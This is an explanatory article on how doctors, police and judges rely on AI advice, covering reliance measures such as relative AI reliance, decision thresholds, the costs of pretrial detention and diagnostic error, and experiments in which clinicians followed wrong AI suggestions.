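# Reliance on AI Advice in Medical Diagnosis, Policing and the Courts

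## What is AI advice, and how is reliance on it measured?

AI advice is a prediction, score, match, recommendation or text that software gives to a person who makes the final decision. Doctors get it when they read scans, police officers when they search for a face or gauge how dangerous a suspect is, and judges when they decide whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. Some of the software is new and complex, and some does little more than add up numbers on a form. Researchers use the word "reliance" for what the person does with the advice.

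### What goes in, what comes out and who decides

Three invented cases show the arrangement.

A woman comes to an emergency department after falling on her hand. Her wrist X-ray goes into a program trained on several hundred thousand earlier X-rays. The program returns the words "fracture suspected" and a box around one small bone. A junior doctor looks at the X-ray, the box and the swollen wrist, and chooses between a cast and a bandage.

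Suppose a detective uploads a blurred still of a thief from a shop's camera to a face recognition system. The system compares the face with two million custody photographs and returns the twenty closest, ranked by similarity score. The score measures how alike two images are, not the probability that they show the same person. This system returns twenty photographs even if the thief is not in the database. The detective decides which of the people shown, if any, to investigate.

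A clerk in a courtroom types in a defendant's age, current charge, previous convictions and missed court dates. A formula adds up points and gives him a 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, with a recommendation to release him on condition that he reports to an officer every month. The judge hears both lawyers and decides.

These outputs leave different amounts of work to the person. With a bare score, the person must decide what counts as high. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that the choice of threshold is a matter of values, because a low threshold flags more people who would never have reoffended (false positives) and a high one misses more who would (false negatives). A category such as "high risk" already includes that choice, and the judge may not know what threshold was used. A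 recommendation goes further and proposes an action. A ranked list encourages the person to choose from it, though the right answer may not be on it. Free text is the least structured form. A language model, an AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers questions and writes text, can draft an entire ruling for a judge that is sound in some paragraphs and wrong in others.

The label "AI" also covers both simple scoring methods and machine learning, in which a program derives its own rule from a large number of examples. Most risk assessment instruments in courts are point scales or simple statistical formulas. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial score from the United States, uses nine factors. Its designers appear to have estimated the weights with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and then rounded them to whole numbers to make them easier to add. COMPAS,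 a commercial instrument, is less open, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it arrived at something close to a weighted sum. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised, which courts and probation services use in many countries, dates from the 1990s and grew out of clinical psychology. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one risk tool in use that relies on machine learning, a system at Pennsylvania's parole board that combines the results of many decision trees. Fracture detectors, face recognition and language models, by contrast, all use machine learning. A defence lawyer with the published formula can recompute a point-scale score by hand, but nobody can check a face match that way.

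### Following, overriding and merely agreeing

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a feeling. Trust is not the only reason people follow a system, since they also do so to save time or reduce their workload. A detective who thinks little of face recognition may still pursue the first name on the list because there is no other lead.

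Over-reliance means following wrong advice when the person would have decided correctly without it. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice and deciding wrongly. Both terms describe what happened in a particular case, whereas automation bias is a tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. This tendency does no harm when the machine is right, and a doctor without it can still over-rely if she checks the image, is unsure, and then defers to the AI's wrong advice.

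An override is a decision that departs from the software's recommendation. The term doesn't imply a mistake, since the human is there to override bad advice. A person can also override a recommendation while agreeing with the prediction behind it. A judge at sentencing, for example, may accept that a man is unlikely to reoffend but still imprison him because the crime was serious or because she wants to deter others.

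Agreement with the software does not by itself show reliance on it. A doctor whose diagnosis matches the program's may have deferred to it, or she may have seen the fracture herself before noticing that the program had marked it. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), who had lay people tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with an AI tool, state that reliance cannot be inferred when a person's first judgement matches the advice. Yet about half of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) used a looser scoring, which counts any wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, including mistakes the person would have made alone.

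### Two measures, worked through on 100 X-rays

The remedy is to ask for an answer before showing the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built two measures on this design. The person decides, sees the advice and decides again. Cases in which the first answer and the advice agree drop out, which leaves two groups:

- **Relative AI reliance**: of the cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched.
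- **Relative self-reliance**: of the cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Both run from 0 to 100%, and a person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on each.

In an invented example, three doctors, Ames, Boyd and Cole, judge whether each of 100 wrist X-rays shows a fracture, then see the software's advice. Their first answers are identical, with 70 right, and the software gets 80 right. Both the doctors and the software are right on 60 X-rays and wrong on 10. No doctor changes an answer when the software agrees with it, so their answers can change only on the other 30, where the software disagrees.

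| | Films | Ames: right at the end | Boyd: right at the end | Cole: right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and AI both right | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Doctor first wrong, AI right | 20 | 12 | 4 | 15 |
| Doctor first right, AI wrong | 10 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Doctor and AI both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total right** | **100** | **79** | **69** | **83** |
| Relative AI reliance | | 60% | 20% | 75% |
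| Relative self-reliance | | 70% | 50% | 80% |

Ames gains 12 correct answers by following the software and loses 3 of her own. She ends at 79, nine better than she was alone and one worse than the software alone. Boyd gains 4 and loses 5, so the advice makes him slightly worse, even though the tool is better than he is. Cole does better than both the software and her own unaided score. Schemmer and colleagues show that this happens when a person corrects more AI errors than she rejects pieces of good advice. Cole meets this condition because she corrects 8 errors and rejects 5 pieces of good advice. Ames corrects 7 and rejects 8, so she does not.

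Ames's results also show that agreement alone reveals little about reliance. Her final answer matches the software's on 85 films, and 13 of those answers are wrong. Under the looser scoring, all 13 count as over-reliance. But she had made the same mistake on 10 of those films before she saw any advice, so only 3 are cases of over-reliance.

Real figures look more like a mild version of Ames. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on skin cancer, colonoscopy, re-arrest and several less weighty matters, such as hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of cases the AI was right and the person was initially wrong, and people adopted its answer in only 34% of these. In 13% the AI was wrong and the person was initially right, and people kept their answer in 80% of these. Per 100 cases, people corrected about seven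 errors and introduced two or three, which is a modest gain, but they rejected about fourteen pieces of good advice, so they missed more correct answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues had the same pattern with a worse result. Its 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and the researchers chose the reviews so that the advice was right exactly half the time. Among those who saw the advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. Accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Few doctors or judges would keep using a tool that is wrong half the time, so the accuracy figures matter less here than the finding that people can resist most bad advice and still be no more accurate than they were without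 it.

Asking people to decide before they see the advice changes the task. Someone who has committed to an answer may cling to it, which would lower relative AI reliance, and the effort of judging independently may protect against over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Many professionals also see the advice and the case together, so they give no first answer to compare with their final one. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used the decide-first design and 20 tested lay people. Their percentages are therefore weak evidence of how much a radiologist relies on AI when the image already shows its markings.

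When people see the advice at the same time as the case, researchers can still count how often they follow it, but can conclude very little from the count. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the example of a tool that is right on 7 cases out of 10 and a person who follows it on 7 out of 10. If she overrides the three wrong recommendations, she gets all ten cases right. If she overrides three correct ones instead, she gets only four right. If she overrides at random, she can expect to get 58% right (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Because the same rate of following is compatible with any of these results, a court that reports only how often its judges follow a score reveals almost nothing about the quality of their decisions.

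When the advice is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between it and their first estimate. For example, a judge who first puts a risk at 20%, sees a score of 60% and settles on 30% has a weight of one quarter. No measure of this kind works well for free text, because a person can follow part of the advice and override the rest, as when a judge keeps nine paragraphs of a draft ruling and strikes out the tenth. Ibrahim and colleagues also note that a language model's answer can be partly correct, or can concern a matter with no agreed right answer, and that its fluency hides the errors.

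### Was following the advice a good bet?

Both measures depend on whether the advice turned out to be right, which is known only in hindsight. On the 30 films where Ames and the software disagreed, the software was right 20 times. A doctor who knew only that would do best to follow the software on all 30. She would then be counted as over-relying on the 10 films where it was wrong, even though following it was the better choice each time given what she knew.

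*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from her own. The paper compares this rate with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how often the person and the AI are each right in each kind of case, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. A person relies too much on the AI if her rate is above the ideal one, and too little if it is below.

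Suppose that 20 of the 30 disputed films are sharp and 10 are blurred, and that the software was right on 17 of the sharp films but only 3 of the blurred ones. The ideal doctor follows the software on every sharp film and trusts her own judgment on every blurred one. She therefore follows it on 67% of the disputed films and gets 24 right. Ames followed it on 15 of the 30, or 50%, and got 19 right, five fewer than the ideal, so by this standard she relies on it too little. An ideal doctor who could follow the software only 15 times would do so only on sharp films and could expect 20.5 right answers. Ames therefore lost 3.5 right answers by following the software too seldom, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and another 1.5 by following it on the wrong films, which they call discrimination loss.

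Telling people how accurate the tool is may reduce reliance loss, but reducing discrimination loss calls for helping them spot the cases where it fails. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that used questions from the American law school admission test. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. The participants did follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but nearly all of their loss was discrimination loss, which came from following it on the wrong questions.

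People misjudge advice partly because it often repeats what they already know. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) define the benefit of advice as a gain minus a penalty. The gain is what the AI would add to a person's own knowledge if she used both perfectly. The penalty is what she loses by using them imperfectly, and advice does harm when the penalty is larger than the gain. The penalty they study comes from counting shared evidence twice. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease (the base rate), so the odds are 1 to 9, and a blood test multiplies them by six, to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. The software, using the same blood test, also returns a high risk. A doctor who takes this for independent confirmation multiplies by six again and gets 36 to 9, or 80%. A judge who reads a list of missed court dates, and then a score based largely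 on that list, can make the same mistake.

In their model, a person who double-counts the evidence she shares with the AI still gains from its advice if the overlap is small. With a moderate overlap, a strong tool improves her decisions but a weak one makes them worse. With a large overlap, it is always best to use either the person alone or the AI alone. These results describe an idealised reasoner whose habit of double-counting is fixed, though training might weaken it. They explain how accurate advice can damage a decision even when nobody is lazy or credulous.

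### Three questions about one tool

A claim that a tool "works" can mean that it predicts well, that it outperforms the professional, or that the professional decides better with it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi organized their review around these three meanings because showing that one is true doesn't establish the others.

How well a tool predicts is the easiest thing to test, but accuracy alone is not enough. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a formula that predicts "no" for everybody is right more than 95% of the time but useless. Researchers prefer the area under the curve, which is roughly the chance that the tool ranks a random person who reoffended as higher risk than a random person who did not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. One systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS, found values between 0.64 and 0.73.

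Finding out whether the tool beats the professional requires comparing AI alone with human alone, which is hard to do with court data. A judge sees things that the formula leaves out, some informative and some merely distracting. Courts also learn whether a released defendant reoffends but never whether a jailed one would have, which researchers call the selective labels problem. This problem also undermines the two reliance measures, because they need a known right answer for every case. In medicine, later tests may provide that answer, for example by showing whether a wrist was broken.

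Testing whether professionals decide better with an AI tool requires comparing their decisions with and without it on similar cases. Even an accurate risk score won't improve judges' decisions if they disregard it. The first randomised field trial of such a score, in Dane County, Wisconsin, found no significant difference in judges' error rates with and without the score.

Assisted decisions can also be better than the tool's own advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports on a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations improved on the original doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave six complex decisions to 228 American critical care physicians. Those who saw the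 plain recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the system. The researchers think that poor advice prompted the physicians to reconsider their own assessment. But these figures compare assisted doctors with the tool alone, so they do not show whether the same doctors would have done better or worse without advice.

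## What do patients, suspects and defendants lose when a decision is wrong?

What people lose depends on the direction of the mistake, but measures of reliance give every wrong answer the same weight. A doctor who sees cancer where there is none puts a healthy patient through a biopsy or an operation, while one who misses a cancer lets it grow. Police who trust a false face match arrest an innocent person while the real offender stays free, so one wrong match produces both kinds of error. Officers who overestimate the danger a man poses to his partner may lock him up needlessly, and if they underestimate it, the partner is left unprotected. A judge at a bail hearing can jail a defendant who would have come to court and harmed nobody, or release one who then commits a crime.

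In medicine, a missed diagnosis and a false alarm both harm mainly the patient, who can say which she fears more. In policing and the courts, the two kinds of error harm different people. A needless detention harms the defendant and his family, while a mistaken release can lead to a crime against a stranger. The court cannot ask that stranger what risk she would accept, because nobody knows in advance who she will be.

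### How high must a risk be before someone acts on it?

Decision theory has a rule for this. Let p be the probability that the patient is ill or that the defendant will offend, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Acting costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, because it is a mistake only if the person is healthy or harmless. Holding back costs p × C_FN on average. Acting is therefore the better choice when

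p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The losses need not be measured in money, since only their ratio matters. Medicine has had formal versions of the rule since at least 1980, when *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* derived one threshold for testing a patient and another for treating without a test.

Many doctors can say how many biopsies they would do to find one cancer, though few could put a number on the harm of missing one. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* describes a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. Her threshold is therefore a 10% risk, or odds of 1 to 9, which means she treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man who wants a biopsy only if his risk is at least 20% treats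 a missed cancer as four times worse. At a risk of 15%, the doctor would do the biopsy and the man would refuse it, even if they agreed on all the medical facts.

The simple formula assumes that patients lose nothing when a decision is right. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example in which a patient's loss is 95 if a disease goes undetected, 15 if it is detected and treated, and 5 if an intervention is needless. Missing the disease therefore adds only 80 to the loss the patient would have had with treatment, so the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or 5.9%, instead of the 5% that the simple formula gives.

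Small changes in the risk threshold for a biopsy can matter to patients. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* describes a model that estimates the risk of significant prostate cancer from MRI findings and a blood marker. In about 260 patients, a 25% threshold avoided 44 biopsies compared with a standard rule and missed no additional significant cancers. A 30% threshold avoided 65. Of the 21 additional men spared a biopsy, 15 had no significant cancer and six had one that was missed. The researchers suggest that a higher threshold may suit men who particularly want to avoid a biopsy or who have a limited life expectancy.

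The arithmetic is the same for detention. Suppose a score puts a defendant's chance of committing a crime after release at 30%. A judge who considers such a crime four times as bad as a needless detention has a threshold of 20% and detains him. A judge who considers them equally bad has a threshold of 50% and releases him. A judge who considers a needless detention twice as bad as the crime has a threshold of 67% and also releases him. If the court detains 100 people with this score, 30 of them would have committed a crime if released and 70 would not. If the court detains everyone labelled "high risk" and the label starts at 30%, it makes the same decision as the first judge, perhaps without realizing it.

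The threshold should also depend on what the score predicts. A missed court date does less harm than an assault, so it takes a higher probability to justify jail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether violent crimes should have a lower cutoff than others, which no accuracy study can settle. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the PSA gives separate scores for missing court, new crime and new violent crime. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues explain in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) that a fixed formula then combines the scores with other information, such as the jurisdiction's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour, and recommends either cash bail or release on a signature. Part of the value judgment is therefore made by whoever sets that tolerance, before the judge sees the case.

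### What does jail before trial do to a defendant?

To set C_FP for detention, a court needs to know how detention affects people. Researchers can estimate this because many courts assign cases to bail judges more or less at random, and some judges are stricter than others. Similar defendants therefore end up in jail or at home partly by luck, and later differences between them show the effect of detention. Simply comparing all detained and released defendants would mislead, because judges tend to detain those with longer records and weaker prospects.

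*The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) applies this method to Philadelphia and Miami. The sample held over 420,000 defendants, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018). Release after the bail hearing cut the probability of a guilty finding by 14 percentage points, mostly because guilty pleas fell by 10.8 points. Released defendants probably plead guilty less often because they have more bargaining power, whereas a defendant in jail may accept a plea to get home sooner. *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021) uses the same data and reports that over 40% of the people detained in the two cities were never convicted and nearly 70% served no time beyond their pretrial detention.

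The evidence on work is weaker. Detention lowered the chance of formal employment three to four years later by 9.4 percentage points, from an average of about 38%. The standard error was 5.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of 2. Dobbie and Yang put the lifetime loss at about $29,000 per person in earnings and benefits. Nearly two thirds of that sum comes from an estimated earnings loss of $948 a year, which is smaller than its standard error of $1,128. *The effect of pretrial detention on labor market outcomes* (2021), a working paper from Chile, studied people who were free after their verdict. Detention reduced their formal employment by 10% and their wages by 11% in the following six months, and the effects were smaller but still present at two years. The journal version carries a 2025 correction, so the exact figures are uncertain.

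Other studies agree that pretrial detention leads to more convictions, but their estimates of the increase vary widely. *Distortion of Justice* estimates an increase of 6.2 percentage points in Philadelphia, compared with an average conviction rate of 49%. *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Sentencing Outcomes* (Dominguez and Lazcano, 2025) cites an estimate of 13 points for New York City and finds a rise from 53% to 76% in Chile. *Pretrial detention and conviction* estimates an increase of 48 points in Bogotá.

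Detention can increase convictions without increasing convictions of innocent people. In Chile, much of its effect on conviction arises because a jailed defendant cannot miss his trial, and some of the extra convictions may be of guilty people who would otherwise have stayed away. But pleas matter there too. After a 2016 law opened plea bargaining to robbery cases, the effect of detention on conviction grew by 29 points for robbery and hardly changed for other crimes. The law also raised sentences, so Dominguez and Lazcano cannot isolate the effect of plea bargaining.

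The method also relies on assumptions that may not hold, including that a strict judge affects the outcome only by detaining more people. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) tested the method's assumptions on Philadelphia data and rejected them for three of four offence types, but not when all cases were pooled. The pooled estimates are therefore safer to rely on than any breakdown by offence.

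Researchers disagree most about later crime. Dobbie and colleagues found no net effect. In *Locked up and awaiting trial*, DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque compared people held for more than a week with people released within a day in three American jail systems. They found that detention led to more missed court dates and more new arrests. They also describe a study of minor offences in Harris County, Texas, in which detention prevented some crime at first, but by eighteen months detained people faced 30% more new felony charges. If that pattern is general, jail partly postpones crime instead of preventing it, and the threshold for detention should be higher than a count of pretrial crimes alone suggests.

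None of these studies measured the effect of AI advice. But the judge comparisons describe defendants on whom judges disagree, and a risk score is most likely to change the decision in those cases.

### How much harm do diagnostic errors do?

*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) gives the broadest American estimate of harm from missed disease. It starts with 13.7 million new cases a year of dangerous vascular events, infections and cancers. Clinical studies suggested that doctors miss or delay the diagnosis in 11.1% of these cases and that 4.4% of all these patients die or are permanently disabled as a result, about 600,000 people a year. These diseases account for roughly three quarters of serious harm from diagnostic error, so the estimate for all diseases is 795,000 people a year, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000.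 More conservative assumptions gave 549,000. The estimate is extrapolated from 2012–2014 disease data, but its range is narrower than that of earlier estimates, which ran from 40,000 to 4 million.

Reviewers examined the records of 675 of 9,147 general medical patients at one American hospital and estimated that about 7% of all such patients suffered a harmful diagnostic error and 1% a severely harmful one. They judged 85% of the harmful errors preventable, according to BMJ Group's *Most preventable, underscoring need for new approaches to surveillance, say researchers*. A Swiss study, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, found errors in 52 of 347 patients. Of these, 43 came to some harm and five to major harm. In English general practice, *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* cites a rate of 35.6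 cases of avoidable significant harm per 100,000 patients a year, about 60% of them due to diagnostic error. These rates are not directly comparable, because hospital patients are sicker than those who visit a family doctor and reviewers differ in what they count as an error.

Newman-Toker and colleagues counted only harm from missed and delayed diagnoses, not harm from unnecessary tests or from overdiagnosis, which means finding and treating a real condition that would never have troubled the patient. A hospital that used the 795,000 figure to justify a more sensitive AI tool would be counting only one of the two kinds of harm in the threshold formula.

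### Why do some mistakes never come to light?

The selective labels problem gives judges who fear blame a reason to detain defendants. No one can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so a needless detention looks as if it worked. But if a released defendant commits a crime, there is a police report, a victim and perhaps a newspaper story naming the judge.

The problem also distorts data. In the New York City bail records used in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025), every detained defendant has a misconduct rate of zero, because a person in jail cannot miss court or reoffend. A tool trained on those zeros would rate detained people as safe to release, but if its developer left them out, it would have no direct evidence about the kinds of people judges always detain. The outcome of a detained person's case doesn't fill that gap. Advancing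 Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Research in 2025 Covers Broad Array of System Practices* reports that in one New Mexico court, 43% of the cases in which judges had granted a prosecutor's request for detention ended without a prosecution. That is some evidence about the charges, but it doesn't show whether those people would have offended if released.

Ben-Michael and colleagues show how a randomised trial can avoid part of the problem. In an invented example with 2,000 defendants, a coin toss decides whether the judge sees a risk score.

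| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Detained | 300 | 350 |
| Released | 700 | 650 |
| Released and then offended | 140 | 120 |

Because the two groups were formed at random, about the same number of people in each, N, would offend if everyone were released. The judge detained N − 140 of them without the score and N − 120 with it. The difference is 20, whatever the value of N. Total detentions rose by 50, so the other 30 extra detentions were of people who would not have offended. The calculation assumes that the score affects what defendants do only through the judge's decision. The score improved outcomes only if a crime after release is more than 1.5 times as bad as a needless detention, which is a value judgment the calculation can't settle.

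In medicine, too, the hidden mistakes are often false positives. A missed cancer is usually discovered eventually, but a patient whose surgeon removes a tumour that would never have grown is likely to believe that the operation saved her. In policing, by contrast, false negatives can stay hidden. An innocent man knows that his arrest is a mistake, but a detective may never find out that a face search failed to return the real thief.

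### What changes when everyone uses the same tool?

Suppose each doctor in a region misses 10% of wrist fractures, independently of the others. If a patient gets a second opinion, the chance that both doctors miss her fracture is only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose all the doctors defer to one program that also misses 10%, always fractures of the same small bone. First readings are wrong as often as before, but a second opinion no longer helps, and patients with that injury go home untreated from every hospital. Real doctors share training and blind spots, so a human second opinion protects patients less than the 1% suggests, but doctors who rely on the same program have far more errors in common. However, once somebody finds the program's fault, a single correction can fix it everywhere.

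A defendant's fate depends partly on which judge hears the case, and a shared risk score could reduce that element of luck. But a score that overrates the danger of people with a certain kind of record will do so in every courtroom that uses it. Dobbie and Yang report that more than 39 American jurisdictions had adopted risk assessment instruments such as the PSA by 2021. Widespread use of the same score could also make its errors harder to discover. Researchers were able to learn how detention affects people because strict and lenient judges treated similar defendants differently. If every judge detained everyone above the same score, researchers would have no similar defendants who had been released to compare them with, and so could not show that the score was wrong.

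## When do doctors follow wrong diagnostic advice?

Diagnostic software makes mistakes, and hospitals count on doctors to catch them. Researchers test how often doctors do so by putting errors into the advice or choosing cases that the software gets wrong. In most of these experiments, doctors did much worse with wrong advice than with right advice. Several of the experiments had no group that worked without advice, which makes it harder to tell how many of the doctors' mistakes the advice caused.

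### Errors planted in a chatbot's answers

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to judge a model's output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) alongside their usual references. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

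Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The score covered how physicians weighed the evidence and chose the next tests, as well as their diagnosis. For the first-choice diagnosis alone, the figures were 90.5% and 76.1%.

These averages understate the effect, since the advice was wrong in only three of the error group's six cases. If those physicians got 90.5% right on the other three cases, matching the other group's average, they must have got about 62% right on the cases with wrong advice to average 76.1% overall. Wrong advice would then have lowered accuracy by about 29 percentage points in those cases, though the physicians still diagnosed most of them correctly. Some may never have seen the errors, because only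 about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so it measures how much worse physicians did with bad advice than with good advice. Good advice may have raised the first group's scores above what its members would have achieved alone. If unaided physicians would have scored 80%, for instance, then 4.9 of the 11.6 points between the raw averages would reflect the benefit of good advice, and only 6.7 would reflect the harm from bad advice. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that trained doctors can be misled but not whether the training helped. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of warning cues, also recruited only AI-trained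 physicians.

### How many of the mistakes would doctors have made anyway?

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) includes the comparison that Qazi's trial lacked. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. An AI assistant transcribed each conversation and suggested diagnoses. The study randomized whether the doctor saw the suggestions or the assistant only ran in the background.

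The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations. Doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (56.9%), compared with 19 of 47 (40.4%) for doctors who did not see it. At the lower rate, doctors would have made about 21 of the 29 mistakes without the advice, so the advice would account for about eight. Even that effect is uncertain, because the adjusted difference of 17 percentage points has a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8. The researchers had picked difficult cases, in which misleading symptoms may have led doctors and software to the same wrong answer. The authors' listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

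The harm is clearer on scans. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from England's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers seem to have been reassured when the AI marked nothing. The test contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening would.

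Wrong advice can leave doctors less accurate than no advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they read the same scans alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals who were significantly less accurate with wrong advice than with none.

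### Skin diagnosis by the public, students and doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found a more reassuring result for doctors. They tested 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students on twelve photographs of skin each. Software gave advice in one of four forms: a prediction with only a confidence level, a heat map of the areas that most influenced the prediction, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a plain-language explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

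The lay people had to tell harmless moles from melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The advice was right on ten of their images and wrong on two. Their accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Form of advice | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Plain-language explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

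The plain-language explanation made people follow the software more, whether it was right or wrong. The explanation still helped on balance, because the software was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate tool, the gains and losses would cancel out at about 61% accuracy. The explanations seldom described anything that wasn't there. When the software mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry, which a lay person could see in the photograph.

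The physicians had a much harder task. They saw a photograph and typed in up to three diagnoses, with only an auto-complete list of 445 skin diseases to help them. Most of the images showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a lymphoma of the skin, and the rest showed one of 30 other common conditions. The advice was wrong on two or three of the twelve images. Wrong advice changed the physicians' accuracy by about two points at most, whatever form it took. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports Xu's explanation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the software against it, whereas a lay person uses the software's reasoning to form an opinion.

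However, the physicians' accuracy could not fall much, because their first diagnosis, made without AI, was right only 11.5% of the time. The 153 physicians saw wrong advice about 380 times. If those images were as hard as the rest, the physicians would have diagnosed only about 44 of them correctly without AI, spread over four forms of advice. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with another from the software would have had the same measured accuracy, though a real patient might then have received a different wrong treatment. The experiment shows that wrong advice did little damage to accuracy on this task, but not that the physicians resisted it.

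Cusacovich and colleagues' results fit this reading. Showing doctors the AI's suggestions lowered accuracy by 7.7 points in the quarter of cases that unaided doctors had found easiest, but helped considerably on the hardest cases. Because they sorted the cases by the unaided doctors' scores, some may have looked easy only by chance, which may explain part of the drop.

The medical students provide a fairer test of expertise than the lay people, because they did the same task as the physicians. They relied on the software more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues classed participants as deferential if all their correct answers were on images where the software was also correct. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (confidence interval 0.4 to 13). But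 someone who knows little about skin disease will answer incorrectly on the images with wrong advice even if she ignores the software, so the deferential group includes some people who simply lacked knowledge. The same problem weakens the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate than other lay people before they saw any advice (65.8% against 72.5%).

### Does experience protect?

Earlier experiments on X-rays suggest that experienced doctors are less likely to follow wrong advice but still sometimes do. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), whose results Sánchez reports, had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings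 from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for the most experienced.

In the aneurysm study, by contrast, very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable both with and without the false marks. The two results may differ because of the task or the form of the advice. A mark on an artery points to a place that an expert can inspect, while a suggested BI-RADS rating is a conclusion about the whole image. Chance could also easily have affected the aneurysm study's results, since each experience group had only 30 readings.

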